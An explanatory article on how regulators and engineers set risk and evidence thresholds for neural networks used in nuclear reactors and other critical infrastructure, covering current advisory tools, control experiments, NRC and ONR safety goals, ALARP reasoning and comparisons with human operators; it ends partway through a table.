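# Setting Safety Bars for AI in Nuclear Power Stations and Other Critical Infrastructure

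## What a safety bar is, and what AI does in power stations today

A safety bar is the level of risk, or of proven reliability, that a system must meet before anyone may use it. Engineers have set such bars for decades for aircraft, railway signals, chemical works and nuclear reactors, and most of them covered equipment that a specialist could take apart or a program that a specialist could read. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from written rules. If a company wants to use one to help run a nuclear reactor, someone has to decide how safe the network must be and how to check that it is.

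In engineering, risk usually means how often a harmful event happens multiplied by how much harm it does. A pump failure that happens once in ten years and costs £100,000 carries a risk of £10,000 a year. So does an accident that happens once in a million years and costs £10 billion. Few people living near the plant would treat the two as equal, so part of setting a safety bar is deciding how much extra weight to give the rare catastrophe. A common measure for reactors is the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the nuclear fuel, regardless of what they cost.

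A bar on risk sets a limit for the plant itself, such as at most one shutdown-system failure in 10,000 calls. A bar on evidence sets what engineers must show before others accept their safety claims. A system can meet the bar on risk without anyone being able to demonstrate it, and an unsafe system can appear safe for a long time. For example, a shutdown system that fails once in every 100 calls, a hundred times the limit above, still has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of passing 100 tests in a row. A reactor accident does the same harm whatever caused it, so the bar on risk need not change much when a station introduces a neural network, and most of the difficulty comes from the bar on evidence.

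### What keeps a reactor safe

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, a steel vessel holds the fuel. Water at high pressure flows through the fuel, carries the heat to a steam generator and returns to the vessel. In the steam generator, the heat boils water in a separate loop, and the steam drives the turbine. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, hang above the fuel. Lowering them slows the chain reaction, and raising them speeds it up. Instruments around the vessel measure neutron level, temperature, pressure and flow, and two sets of wires run from these instruments.

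One set goes to the control system, which keeps the plant within its normal operating range. It makes small adjustments all day, such as moving a rod or a valve a little when power drifts slightly above its target. The other set goes to the protection system, separate equipment that compares readings with fixed limits and may go months without acting. When enough of its channels (commonly two out of four) register a reading past the limit, it cuts the current to the magnets that hold the rods up, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds. Engineers call this a trip. Cooling has to continue after a trip because the fuel still gives off heat when the chain reaction has stopped. At first, that heat is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat.

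Operators oversee both the control system and the protection system. They read the displays, follow written procedures and can trip the reactor by hand. A containment building surrounds everything to hold in the radioactive material if the rest fails. This design follows the principle of defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident. A fault in the control system should cause nothing worse than an upset, a disturbance serious enough to trigger the protection system, which should then end it.

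A protection system's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when it is needed. If a plant has one upset a year and its protection system fails on one demand in 1,000, an upset will occur without protection once in 1,000 years on average. If the plant adds a second, equally reliable protection system and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is one in a million.

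Independence is hard to achieve, though. Suppose that one failure in 20 has a cause that affects both systems, such as a technician calibrating both sets of sensors with the same faulty instrument. Both systems then fail together about once in 20,000 demands, some 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This is called a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems at once. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors tripped correctly after the earthquake. Then a single tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency diesel generators, and the operators lost the means to cool the fuel. Two copies of the same neural network would also be poor layers of protection, because an input that produces a wrong output from one copy produces it from the other.

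### What a trained model changes

Much industrial control relies on a device simple enough to write on one line, the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller. If *e* is the gap between the power the operators want and the power the instruments measure, the controller's output is

*u* = *K*<sub>p</sub>·*e* + *K*<sub>i</sub>·∫*e* d*t* + *K*<sub>d</sub>·d*e*/d*t*

The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants, can explain what each does, and can work out in advance the range of plant behaviour over which the loop stays stable. Longer conventional programs are harder to check, but in a well-run project every line can still be traced to a written requirement.

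A training procedure sets a neural network's adjustable numbers, of which there are thousands, or many billions in a large language model. No single number corresponds to a requirement. Such a network is an opaque model, meaning that nobody can trace its outputs to design decisions that a person can inspect. It may still do the job better than the PID controller, but an engineer mostly has to test it to find out how it will respond to an unfamiliar combination of readings.

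How much this matters depends on the AI system's job. The system can advise, giving information or a recommendation to a person who decides what to do. It can have limited control, moving a rod or a valve without anyone approving each step, within limits that other equipment enforces. Or the plant can rely on it for protection, to shut down or cool the reactor.

In *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) distinguish advice from control by how they calculate delay. They built a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside a real reactor and takes in its live readings. When the twin advises, the total delay is the time it takes to send the readings to the model, compute a result and display it on a screen. When the twin controls, the last step is instead to send a command back to the reactor. They want the total delay to be under one second in either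 case. An operator who sees the result on a screen can still take ten minutes to think or call a colleague, but when the command goes straight to a rod drive, nobody has time to check it.

### Advice: what American plants have taken up

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters, traces research on AI in nuclear power back several decades in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025). This research includes neural networks that monitor the condition of equipment, programs that diagnose faults, and methods for deciding when a component needs maintenance. Interest came and went, and the IAEA still describes gaps to close before AI can move from research into operational use.

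Nuclear plants have adopted language models faster than that caution might suggest. In October 2026 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length, and the quotations show that the plants accepted help with paperwork. Paperwork is a nuclear plant's main output apart from electricity, because plants document their response to every problem, from a crack in the pavement to a fault in the reactor. The start-up Nuclearn, which has more than 65 US partners, sells software that searches those records and helps staff file documents with the government. Its co-founder Jerrold Vincent accepts "ChatGPT for nuclear" as a fair first description.

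The product with the widest reach is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon released to the whole US fleet in August 2026. It is meant to help plant operators get through massive amounts of documents, according to Axios in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News, in *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, reports that it has two parts so far. One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other finds past events at other plants that resemble the one a user describes, searching by meaning as well as by keyword. The search model behind both was trained on more than 53 million pages of Nuclear Regulatory Commission data. Companion software inside a plant takes a worker's typed question and retrieves the answer from the plant's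 own private servers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Users can therefore, at least in principle, check the language model's answer against the document it came from, which they could not do with a controller.

Before its general release, NIVA had a six-month trial at plants including those of Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. An earlier Atomic Canyon product went into the Diablo Canyon plant in California in 2024, reportedly the first generative AI installed on site at a US nuclear plant. It was also used for retrieval, and Communications of the ACM reported that the plant's owner hoped to cut document searches from hours to seconds.

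Some of the advice relates more directly to plant equipment. Employees at Southern Nuclear have built their own AI agents for maintenance and performance review, and *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) lists awareness of risk during maintenance among the benefits. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant. In research described in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined a fault-diagnosis program with generative AI to give operators the diagnosis in words they can understand quickly. Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding AI to the simulators on which operators train, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*.

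*IEEE Spectrum* wrote that the Nuclearn and NIVA models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". This is right about how the models are connected, but it somewhat understates their influence. If an assistant gives a maintenance planner the wrong torque for a bolt or leaves a step out of a procedure, and the planner doesn't check, the error ends up in the plant. Independent verification and later testing of the equipment may catch it, as they catch human slips now. But somebody has to estimate separately how often they would catch an AI's errors before counting human decisions as a layer of defence.

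Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, wants people to keep making the operating decisions. He expects them to do so for a very long time because of regulation and risk, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

### Limited control: experiments and plans

Researchers have been trying neural networks as reactor controllers since at least the 1990s. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces this work from networks that adjust a reactor's output to follow electricity demand to more recent studies of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error against a score. Several of the recent studies reported that their controllers tracked power changes more closely than a PID controller with fixed constants. The paper also explains why control is a harder test than advice. An estimate of core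 temperature is right or wrong when the model gives it, but a control action changes the reactor, which affects the next reading and the next action. A controller therefore has to be judged on the consequences of a whole sequence of actions, given the limits on how fast the rods can move.

Most of this work happens in simulation because trial and error on a real core is unacceptable. Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), for example, compared reinforcement learning with a PID controller for turning the control drums of a microreactor, a very small reactor that might one day run with few staff. They simulated the reactor with equations for the chain reaction, including feedback from temperature and from xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Such results apply to a real reactor only to the extent that the equations describe it accurately.

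In 2026 the idea was tested on a real reactor, PUR-1 at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory announced the test on 13 July in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), and Patel (2026) reported it to the power industry in September in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*. Computers in Idaho, working with the reactor's digital twin through a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia, calculated how far to move an auxiliary control rod and sent the instructions back. The aim was only to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady. Nuclear News, in *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026), adds that nobody at the Indiana site had to move a rod by hand.

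The test used machine learning only in its later stage. The team began with an ordinary digital control loop, which needs no AI, and then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model running inside simulation software. The laboratory's announcement leaves some doubt about how much of the real rod's movement came from the learned model, and it includes no error figures, running times or comparison between the two stages. The laboratory does state clearly that the reactor's own safety systems had final authority throughout.

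Theos and colleagues describe three interchangeable controllers for their twin: a PID controller, a reinforcement learning controller, and a predictive controller that plans several steps ahead within limits on power, on the rate of change of power and on how strongly the rod may act. They also address lost network data, a hazard that a controller close to the reactor would rarely face. When the network drops data, an estimator fills the gap by running the reactor's equations forward from the last good reading. This works for short gaps, but the longer the gap lasts, the more the controller relies on calculated values instead of measurements from the reactor.

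PUR-1 is also a very low-risk place to try this. Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares the reactor's output to the power that about ten microwave ovens use. Curtiss-Wright, which supplied the digital control system, gives the licensed power as 10 kilowatts and notes that the reactor trips automatically if certain readings pass their limits. A large commercial reactor makes around 300,000 times as much heat. When risk is measured as frequency times consequence, the Purdue team could accept a good deal of uncertainty about frequency because the consequence was so small. A power station could not make that argument. Most American stations also could not copy the experiment soon, because PUR-1 is the only reactor with fully digital instrumentation and control that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed.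 In the others, Purdue reports, digital equipment is mostly confined to sensors.

In July 2026, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a much larger project, ADANES, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, reported it as a plan to put AI into every stage of a reactor's life. ADANES stands for Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, which is a type of reactor, not a type of AI. The core of an accelerator-driven system cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A particle beam supplies the missing neutrons, and the reaction dies away when the beam stops. The coverage credits ADANES with changing the "safety logic" of conventional reactors, but a fair share of that change probably comes from the accelerator-driven design rather than from AI.

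The AI part has five layers: a common store of data, models of the plant's physics, control of the physical system, coordination of AI agents, and "continuous evolution". The control layer would take AI beyond giving advice. If the continuous evolution layer keeps changing the model after its tests, the test results will describe a version that is no longer running. The academy also plans a national platform for verifying the engineering. Zaremba objects that the opacity of today's language models conflicts with what nuclear safety requires, and her account contains no reliability target for any layer. ADANES is still a plan, so there is no operating record yet that could answer her objection.

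American ambitions are similar but less detailed. Larson (2026) reports in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* that Microsoft and the Department of Energy are working on automated reactor control at the national laboratories. At an IAEA symposium, a scientist from the department described an even larger role for AI, which 404 Media interpreted in *Atoms for Algorithms* as replacing people in power plants.

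### Protection

Public reports show no power reactor that relies on a neural network for protection. Zaremba quotes the website *Interesting Engineering* as saying that AI could process the many signals from a running reactor and shut it down in the earliest stages of a mishap. The risks depend largely on whether such a network would work alongside the existing trip system or replace it. If it worked alongside that system and could trigger a shutdown but not block one, its typical mistake would be a needless shutdown, which costs money and disturbs the plant. If it replaced the system, any failure to shut down the reactor on demand would be a failure of the plant's protection, and someone would have to show that such failures were rare enough.

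## Choosing how much risk to accept

Deciding whether failures are rare enough requires a number, or at least a rule for arriving at one. A regulator can set a limit that every plant must meet. The law can require a plant's owner to keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. Or the owner can show that new equipment does at least as well as the person or machine it replaces. Nuclear regulators rely mostly on limits and the duty to keep reducing risk. People who want to automate human work often prefer the comparison, which is the hardest of the three to apply to a reactor.

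### Fixed limits

The best-known early attempt to derive a limit on acceptable risk is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (*Science*, 1969), by the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. He reasoned that people show how much risk they will accept when they drive, ski, work in mines or use electricity, because each activity trades some chance of death for a benefit. Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for each activity, put a money value on the benefit and compared the two. People appeared to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those society imposed on them, such as electricity generation. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much to people could carry about eight times the risk.

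Starr recommended an upper bound and a lower design target for nuclear power, which Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) quote in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. The upper bound was one death a year per 10,000 people, about the risk of routine living. The target was a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. Hazards such as floods and lightning kill about one American in a million each year, which would put the target at one in 100 million. The quotation also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, or one in 10 million, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

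The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues objected that putting up with a risk is different from accepting it. A miner in a town with one employer has not weighed the pit against an equally well-paid job above ground, and someone who bought a car in 1965 may have had no idea how poorly it would protect them in a crash. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to judge how safe each ought to be. The participants thought most current risks too high, and their ratings of existing risk had little to do with their ratings of benefit. The levels of risk they called acceptable did rise with benefit, which partly matched Starr's pattern.

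Seventy-six members of one organisation cannot represent a country, and people can ask for more safety in a questionnaire without giving anything up. The objection still holds, because death rates show the risks people have lived with, and somebody still has to judge whether people should have had to live with them.

American regulators took about a decade to settle on their own safety goals, as Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1980 the commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed trial goals, using coal as one point of comparison. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired station caused 10 to 200 deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. For the same output, the committee wanted a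 nuclear plant to cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths and to aim for fewer than two.

The final policy statement of August 1986 set two numerical objectives. For the average person within a mile of the plant boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. In the 1980s, accidents killed roughly 5 Americans in 10,000 each year and cancer killed roughly 2 in 1,000, so the objectives limited the annual risk to about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. The commission chose 0.1 per cent because it expected that people near a plant would then have no special reason for concern. It did not consider a somewhat higher risk necessarily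 significant.

Nobody can measure risks that small around a working plant, so engineers calculate how often the core would be damaged and how often radioactive material would escape. The 1983 trial version of the policy included an objective of less than one large-scale core melt in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The commission left this objective out of the 1986 statement. In 1987 the advisory committee asked for it again, along with a less than one-in-ten chance that a core melt would lead to a large release. Multiplying the two limits gives one large release in 100,000 years of reactor operation.

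American engineers now use the same two numbers, 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release, meaning one that reaches people before evacuation can protect them. Both appear in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the commission's guidance on changes to existing plants. The 1986 statement also asked the staff to study a stricter guideline of less than one large release, early or late, in a million years. The NRC has since said that the statement influenced its rules, particularly those for deciding when existing plants must make improvements, but is not itself a regulation.

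In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors nine pairs of figures, one pair for each kind of harm, in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020). ONR regards any risk above the upper figure, the basic safety level, as unacceptable. Inspectors stop pressing for improvements when the risk is below the lower figure, the basic safety objective. The table lists the main figures for accidents, with radiation doses in millisieverts (mSv). For comparison, the legal limit on a member of the public's dose from a site's normal operation is 1 mSv a year.

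| Harm from accidents | Upper limit, per year | Lower objective, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the person most at risk, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Dose above 1,000 mSv to someone off the site, from one facility | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Dose of 100–1,000 mSv, likewise | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
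| Dose of 10–100 mSv, likewise | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

The limit for accidents with 100 or more deaths goes back to the 1990 Barnes report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station. Most of those deaths would be cancers from very low radiation doses to very large populations. Analysts count the deaths over 100 years, and only among people in the United Kingdom.

ONR opened a consultation on a new edition in July 2026. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) renames the targets "risk indicators" and the objectives "regulatory focus levels", the latter meant to show where inspectors should spend their time. The accident figures in the table stay the same, but some dose figures rise for normal operation and for the faults a plant's design must cope with. For example, the lower figure for a member of the public in normal operation goes from 0.02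 to 0.1 mSv a year. ONR (2026) planned to publish the final text by the end of the year and to revise the framework again after a government panel on tolerable risk reports. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) had called for government, rather than regulators, to decide how much risk is tolerable.

A fixed limit has the advantage that everyone, including the people who live near the plant, can know it in advance. Engineers can also divide it among the plant's systems, which is hard to do with a duty to be reasonable.

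The limit's main weakness is that a plant meets it through a calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry's risk studies, gives the example of Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah. Recalculation cut the difference to a factor of two. If the figures for sister plants can change that much, a result just under 1 in 10,000 is weak evidence that a plant meets the limit. ONR tells its inspectors to take a pessimistic view when a plant only just meets a target, and to avoid arguments about refining the data to gain a small reduction. A neural network with a poorly known failure rate would make the calculation even less certain.

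Limits can also leave out much of the harm. The Fukushima accident drove well over 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed few of them, if any. An accident like that barely counts against the two American health objectives. In 1980, the advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies but proposed no goal for it. ONR says its figure for 100 deaths is a stand-in for wider damage of this kind.

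Because the limit applies to each reactor, the national risk grows with the number of reactors. If all 94 American reactors had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 per year, the country would expect one core damage accident about every 106 years. With 400 such reactors, it would expect one every 25 years.

Annual averages can also hide the danger of a short AI trial. If a one-week trial makes a reactor 50 times as dangerous as usual, the average risk for the year only about doubles, and the plant may still be under its limit. ONR does not accept a higher risk solely because it is brief. It expects the owner to control the risk during that week, watch the plant more closely and have a way to reverse the change.

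Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI in defence and critical infrastructure should meet the thresholds that nuclear engineering helped to establish, and that democratic institutions, not AI companies, should choose any new ones. They take this division of roles from Starr, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with calculating the risk. For AI in general, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend methods that nuclear regulators would recognise, such as using margins of safety and mapping the likelihood of each severity of harm. They do not set the thresholds themselves, and they warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. Nuclear analysts face the same problem, but they have decades of failure data for pumps and valves.

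### Reducing risk until the cost is out of proportion

Besides meeting the limits, a British owner must by law reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The usual test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Under that test, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer must still adopt a measure if the burden only slightly outweighs the benefit.

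ONR's October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, condenses this into two questions for the owner: what more could be done, and why shouldn't it be done? The owner's ability to afford the measure makes no difference.

The law does not define how gross the disproportion has to be. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, John Locke, a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested that an owner should spend up to three times what a risk reduction is worth when the risk is to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested a multiplier of about two when the risk is low and around ten when it is higher.

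Suppose a station runs an AI controller and is considering adding a guard, a simple conventional device that overrides the controller when it tries to move a rod too far or too fast. The numbers in this example are invented, including the value of £2 million for each death prevented.

- Without the guard, analysts expect 6 severe accidents in a million years of operation. With the guard, they expect one.
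- A severe accident would cause 500 deaths, valued at £1 billion, and £9 billion of clean-up costs and other losses.
- The guard costs £8 million, and the plant has 40 years left to run.

Leaving aside any discount for future years, the guard's expected benefit is

40 years × 0.000005 accidents a year × £10 billion = £2 million

The guard costs four times its benefit, so in an ordinary business decision the owner would reject it. With a multiplier of two, the owner would have to spend only up to £4 million and could still refuse. With a multiplier of ten, the owner would have to spend up to £20 million and so must install the guard. The starting risk of 6 in a million is not far below ONR's upper limit of 1 in 100,000 for accidents with 100 or more deaths, so a multiplier near ten seems right. A second £8 million device that removed all the remaining risk would bring a benefit of only £400,000,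 a twentieth of its cost, and the owner could reasonably leave it out.

Small choices in the analysis change the answer. If the analysts counted only deaths, the first guard's benefit would fall to £200,000 and its cost would be 40 times its benefit. If fitting it required an extra week of shutdown at £1 million a day, the cost would rise to £15 million, or seven and a half times the original benefit. ONR lets owners count lost profit, but not the cost of an outage that would have happened anyway. The calculation also depends on engineers knowing how often the AI controller would cause an accident on its own. If both accident rates were ten times as high, the guard's benefit would be £20 million, which exceeds its cost even without a multiplier.

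ONR accepts cost–benefit analysis only as a supplement to engineering argument, partly because the inputs are so uncertain. American regulators had similar doubts. In 1983 the NRC adopted a trial guideline of $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation dose avoided (a person-rem is one rem, or 10 mSv, to one person). The advisory committee worried that such calculations would become the major factor in safety decisions, and the commission left the guideline out of the 1986 statement.

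ALARP's strength is that the duty tightens as technology improves. A device that cost £50 million ten years ago and costs £2 million now may have become compulsory, with no change in the law. ALARP can also favour the use of AI. If a diagnostic assistant reduced operators' errors at little cost, an owner might have to justify leaving it out.

AI that an owner installs to save money is a harder case. Suppose a system saves £1 million a year but adds one severe accident in a million years. On the figures above, the extra risk costs £10,000 a year, or £100,000 with a multiplier of ten, so the arithmetic favours the AI. ONR's guidance rules out most arguments of this kind. Owners cannot use cost–benefit analysis to reject established good practice unless the alternative is at least as good, and ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides. However, there is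 little established practice for neural networks that control reactors, and for novel risks ONR expects the owner to argue from first principles and to start with the safest option.

The gross disproportion test may be replaced. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that a government taskforce has recommended asking what is proportionate instead. In an earlier case, a judge had called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. If "proportionate" came to mean that the cost should not exceed the benefit, the owner in the example could refuse the first guard as well as the second.

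### Comparison with people

To judge whether an AI does at least as well as an operator, analysts need to know how often operators fail. Nuclear risk studies already include such figures, because operators are one of the plant's layers of defence. Swain and Guttmann compiled the classic set for the NRC in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983). An operator who works through a long written procedure and ticks off each item will skip any given item about 3 times in 1,000. An operator who has the procedure but doesn't use it will skip an item about 1 time in 20. When something goes wrong, the chance that the control-room crew has still not diagnosed it is about 1 in 10 after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 minutes and 1 in 1,000 after half an hour.

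SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, starts from an error rate of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action. Analysts then multiply these rates by factors for the working conditions. For a diagnosis, the factor is 10 when there is barely enough time and 2 when stress is high, so a crew facing both has an estimated 1 in 5 chance of getting the diagnosis wrong.

These figures rest heavily on expert judgement, and Swain and Guttmann attached wide ranges to them. An estimate of 3 errors in 1,000 could be anywhere from 1 to 9 in 1,000. Operators also seldom work alone. According to the handbook, a second person who checks routine work against a written list misses about one error in 10, which lowers the rate of uncaught errors from 3 in 1,000 to 3 in 10,000. An AI that fails once in 1,000 times is therefore more reliable than the lone operator but less reliable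 than the pair, and the pair is the right comparison if the AI would replace both people.

An AI that is only as safe as the people it replaces may not satisfy the public either. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Some judged the risks of self-driving cars and others judged the same risks for cars with human drivers. The self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to fall to about a hundredth of current traffic risk. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attribute part of this demand to drivers' belief that they are better than average, which makes a car as safe as the average driver seem less safe than driving themselves. That explanation applies poorly to reactors, since hardly anyone thinks they could run one better than the operators. But people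 near a power station have no say over its controller, unlike passengers who choose to take a driverless taxi. If Starr was right about imposed risks, the station's neighbours would demand even more safety.

Road traffic also shows that a good comparison requires enough accidents to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*, November 2026). Injury crashes are common enough to make this result convincing. If human drivers have about four per million miles on such streets, they would have had about 1,080 over that distance, against about 190 for Waymo. Chance might move a count of 190 up or down by about 30, which would put the reduction between 79 and 85 per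 cent.

Even Waymo's record covers too few miles to compare its death rate precisely with that of human drivers. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's distance.

Reactor accidents are rarer still. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, the expected number of core-damage accidents across the 94 American reactors would be 0.09 in ten years. Even if AI lowered this by 82 per cent, to about 0.02, the most likely ten-year record would be no accidents with or without the AI, so nobody could tell from that record whether the AI had helped.

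A station can still compare performance on things that happen often. Engineers can measure how far power drifts from its target under the AI and under the PID loop it replaces. They can also count needless trips or errors in maintenance plans. But a controller could hold power more steadily for years and then make matters worse when a sensor fails. To estimate the risk of core damage from frequent events, engineers need a model of how those events lead to damage, so the comparison depends on the same kind of calculation as the fixed limit.

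### Better on average, with new ways to fail

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a bar for safety-critical AI. They argue that AI fails in ways that are unlike human errors and hard to predict, so it should meet the standards for technological systems even when it does a person's job.

A simple calculation supports their concern. Suppose that operators mishandle one upset in 100 and an AI mishandles one in 200, with the same protection system behind both. Operators usually fail because they misread the situation, which doesn't affect the protection system, so it fails one time in 1,000. The AI fails mostly because of faulty sensor readings. Some of the same sensors feed the protection system, so when they are faulty, the protection system fails one time in 100.

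- With operators: 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 unprotected upset in 100,000
- With the AI: 1/200 × 1/100 = 1 unprotected upset in 20,000

The reactor goes unprotected five times as often with the AI, even though the AI makes half as many mistakes. An average error rate is therefore not enough to justify the replacement. Engineers also need to know when the errors happen and what else is likely to be broken at the time.

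Failures can also cluster across stations. Operators at 94 reactors make their mistakes on different days and for different reasons. If every station used the same model, one unfamiliar condition, such as a rare disturbance on the power grid, could cause errors at many of them within the same hour. The yearly total might be lower than before, but the grid and the emergency services would find it harder to cope with failures that happened together. Regulators have sometimes counted deaths in one large accident as worse than the same number spread over many small ones. The American advisory committee's 1980 proposal applied a coefficient of 1.2 to early deaths. If that coefficient works as an exponent, as is usual in such formulas, 100 deaths in one accident count as about 250.

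If an AI system prevented ten accidents for each new one it caused, rejecting it to avoid new kinds of failure would mean accepting the ten. This is a good argument where someone can count both kinds of accident, as Waymo can with injury crashes. Even there, regulators have not excused strange behaviour because of a good average. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they had built most of their good record.

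For reactors, where the counts are missing, regulators could use existing practice to cap the new failures separately. ONR expects owners to consider any new risks a safety measure introduces, and it advises that no single class of accident should account for more than about a tenth of a frequency target. The American advisory committee endorsed the same limit in 1985 for any single major issue or accident. If regulators treated AI failures as one such class, those failures could cause at most one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years under the American working figure, however many human errors the AI prevented.

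## Working out how reliable the AI itself must be

A cap of one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years applies to the whole plant, so a team designing a neural network needs a separate figure for the network, such as how often it may send a valve to the wrong position. Engineers derive that figure from the plant-wide cap in two steps. First, they grade the AI's function by how much harm its failure could cause. Then they allocate the function a share of the plant's permitted risk.

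### Grading the function

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sets out a simple grading scheme. It places an AI system on two scales, the significance of its failure and its autonomy, and divides each scale in two.

| | AI informs or works with a person | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
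|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: most freedom to deploy | Region 2: less time for people to step in, so more depends on upkeep and control of changes |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: someone must check every output robustly | Region 4: the AI has to work, or sturdier equipment has to make up for its failure |

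Autonomy here means responding to situations that nobody programmed the system to handle. A conventional trip system is automatic but not autonomous, because it only compares readings with fixed limits.

Region 4 differs from region 3 in that the plant acts on the AI's output before a person can check it. The regulators' examples of region 4 are control and protection algorithms that use AI. Their examples of region 3 are systems that help people design or maintain safety equipment, where the danger is an error that nobody notices. For example, if an AI drafted the test procedure for a valve and left out a step, a sticking valve could pass its tests for years.

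The regulators do not say how to quantify the risk in each region. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, is more detailed but does not quantify the risk either. It divides autonomy into four levels and rates the risk as low for AI that gives information or advice, medium for AI with limited control and high for fully autonomous AI. These ratings are relative, and advice could still carry a high risk if it misled operators about a critical decision.

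Adelard then considers whether anyone would notice a failure, which the four regions leave out. It calls a failure detectable if conventional monitors would easily catch it or a person would find it obvious. An undetectable failure is typically plausible but wrong, and may go unnoticed until it begins to harm other equipment. For example, a controller that suddenly shuts a valve sets off alarms within seconds, but one that keeps a flow 3 per cent too low because of a drifting sensor may look normal for hours.

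| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
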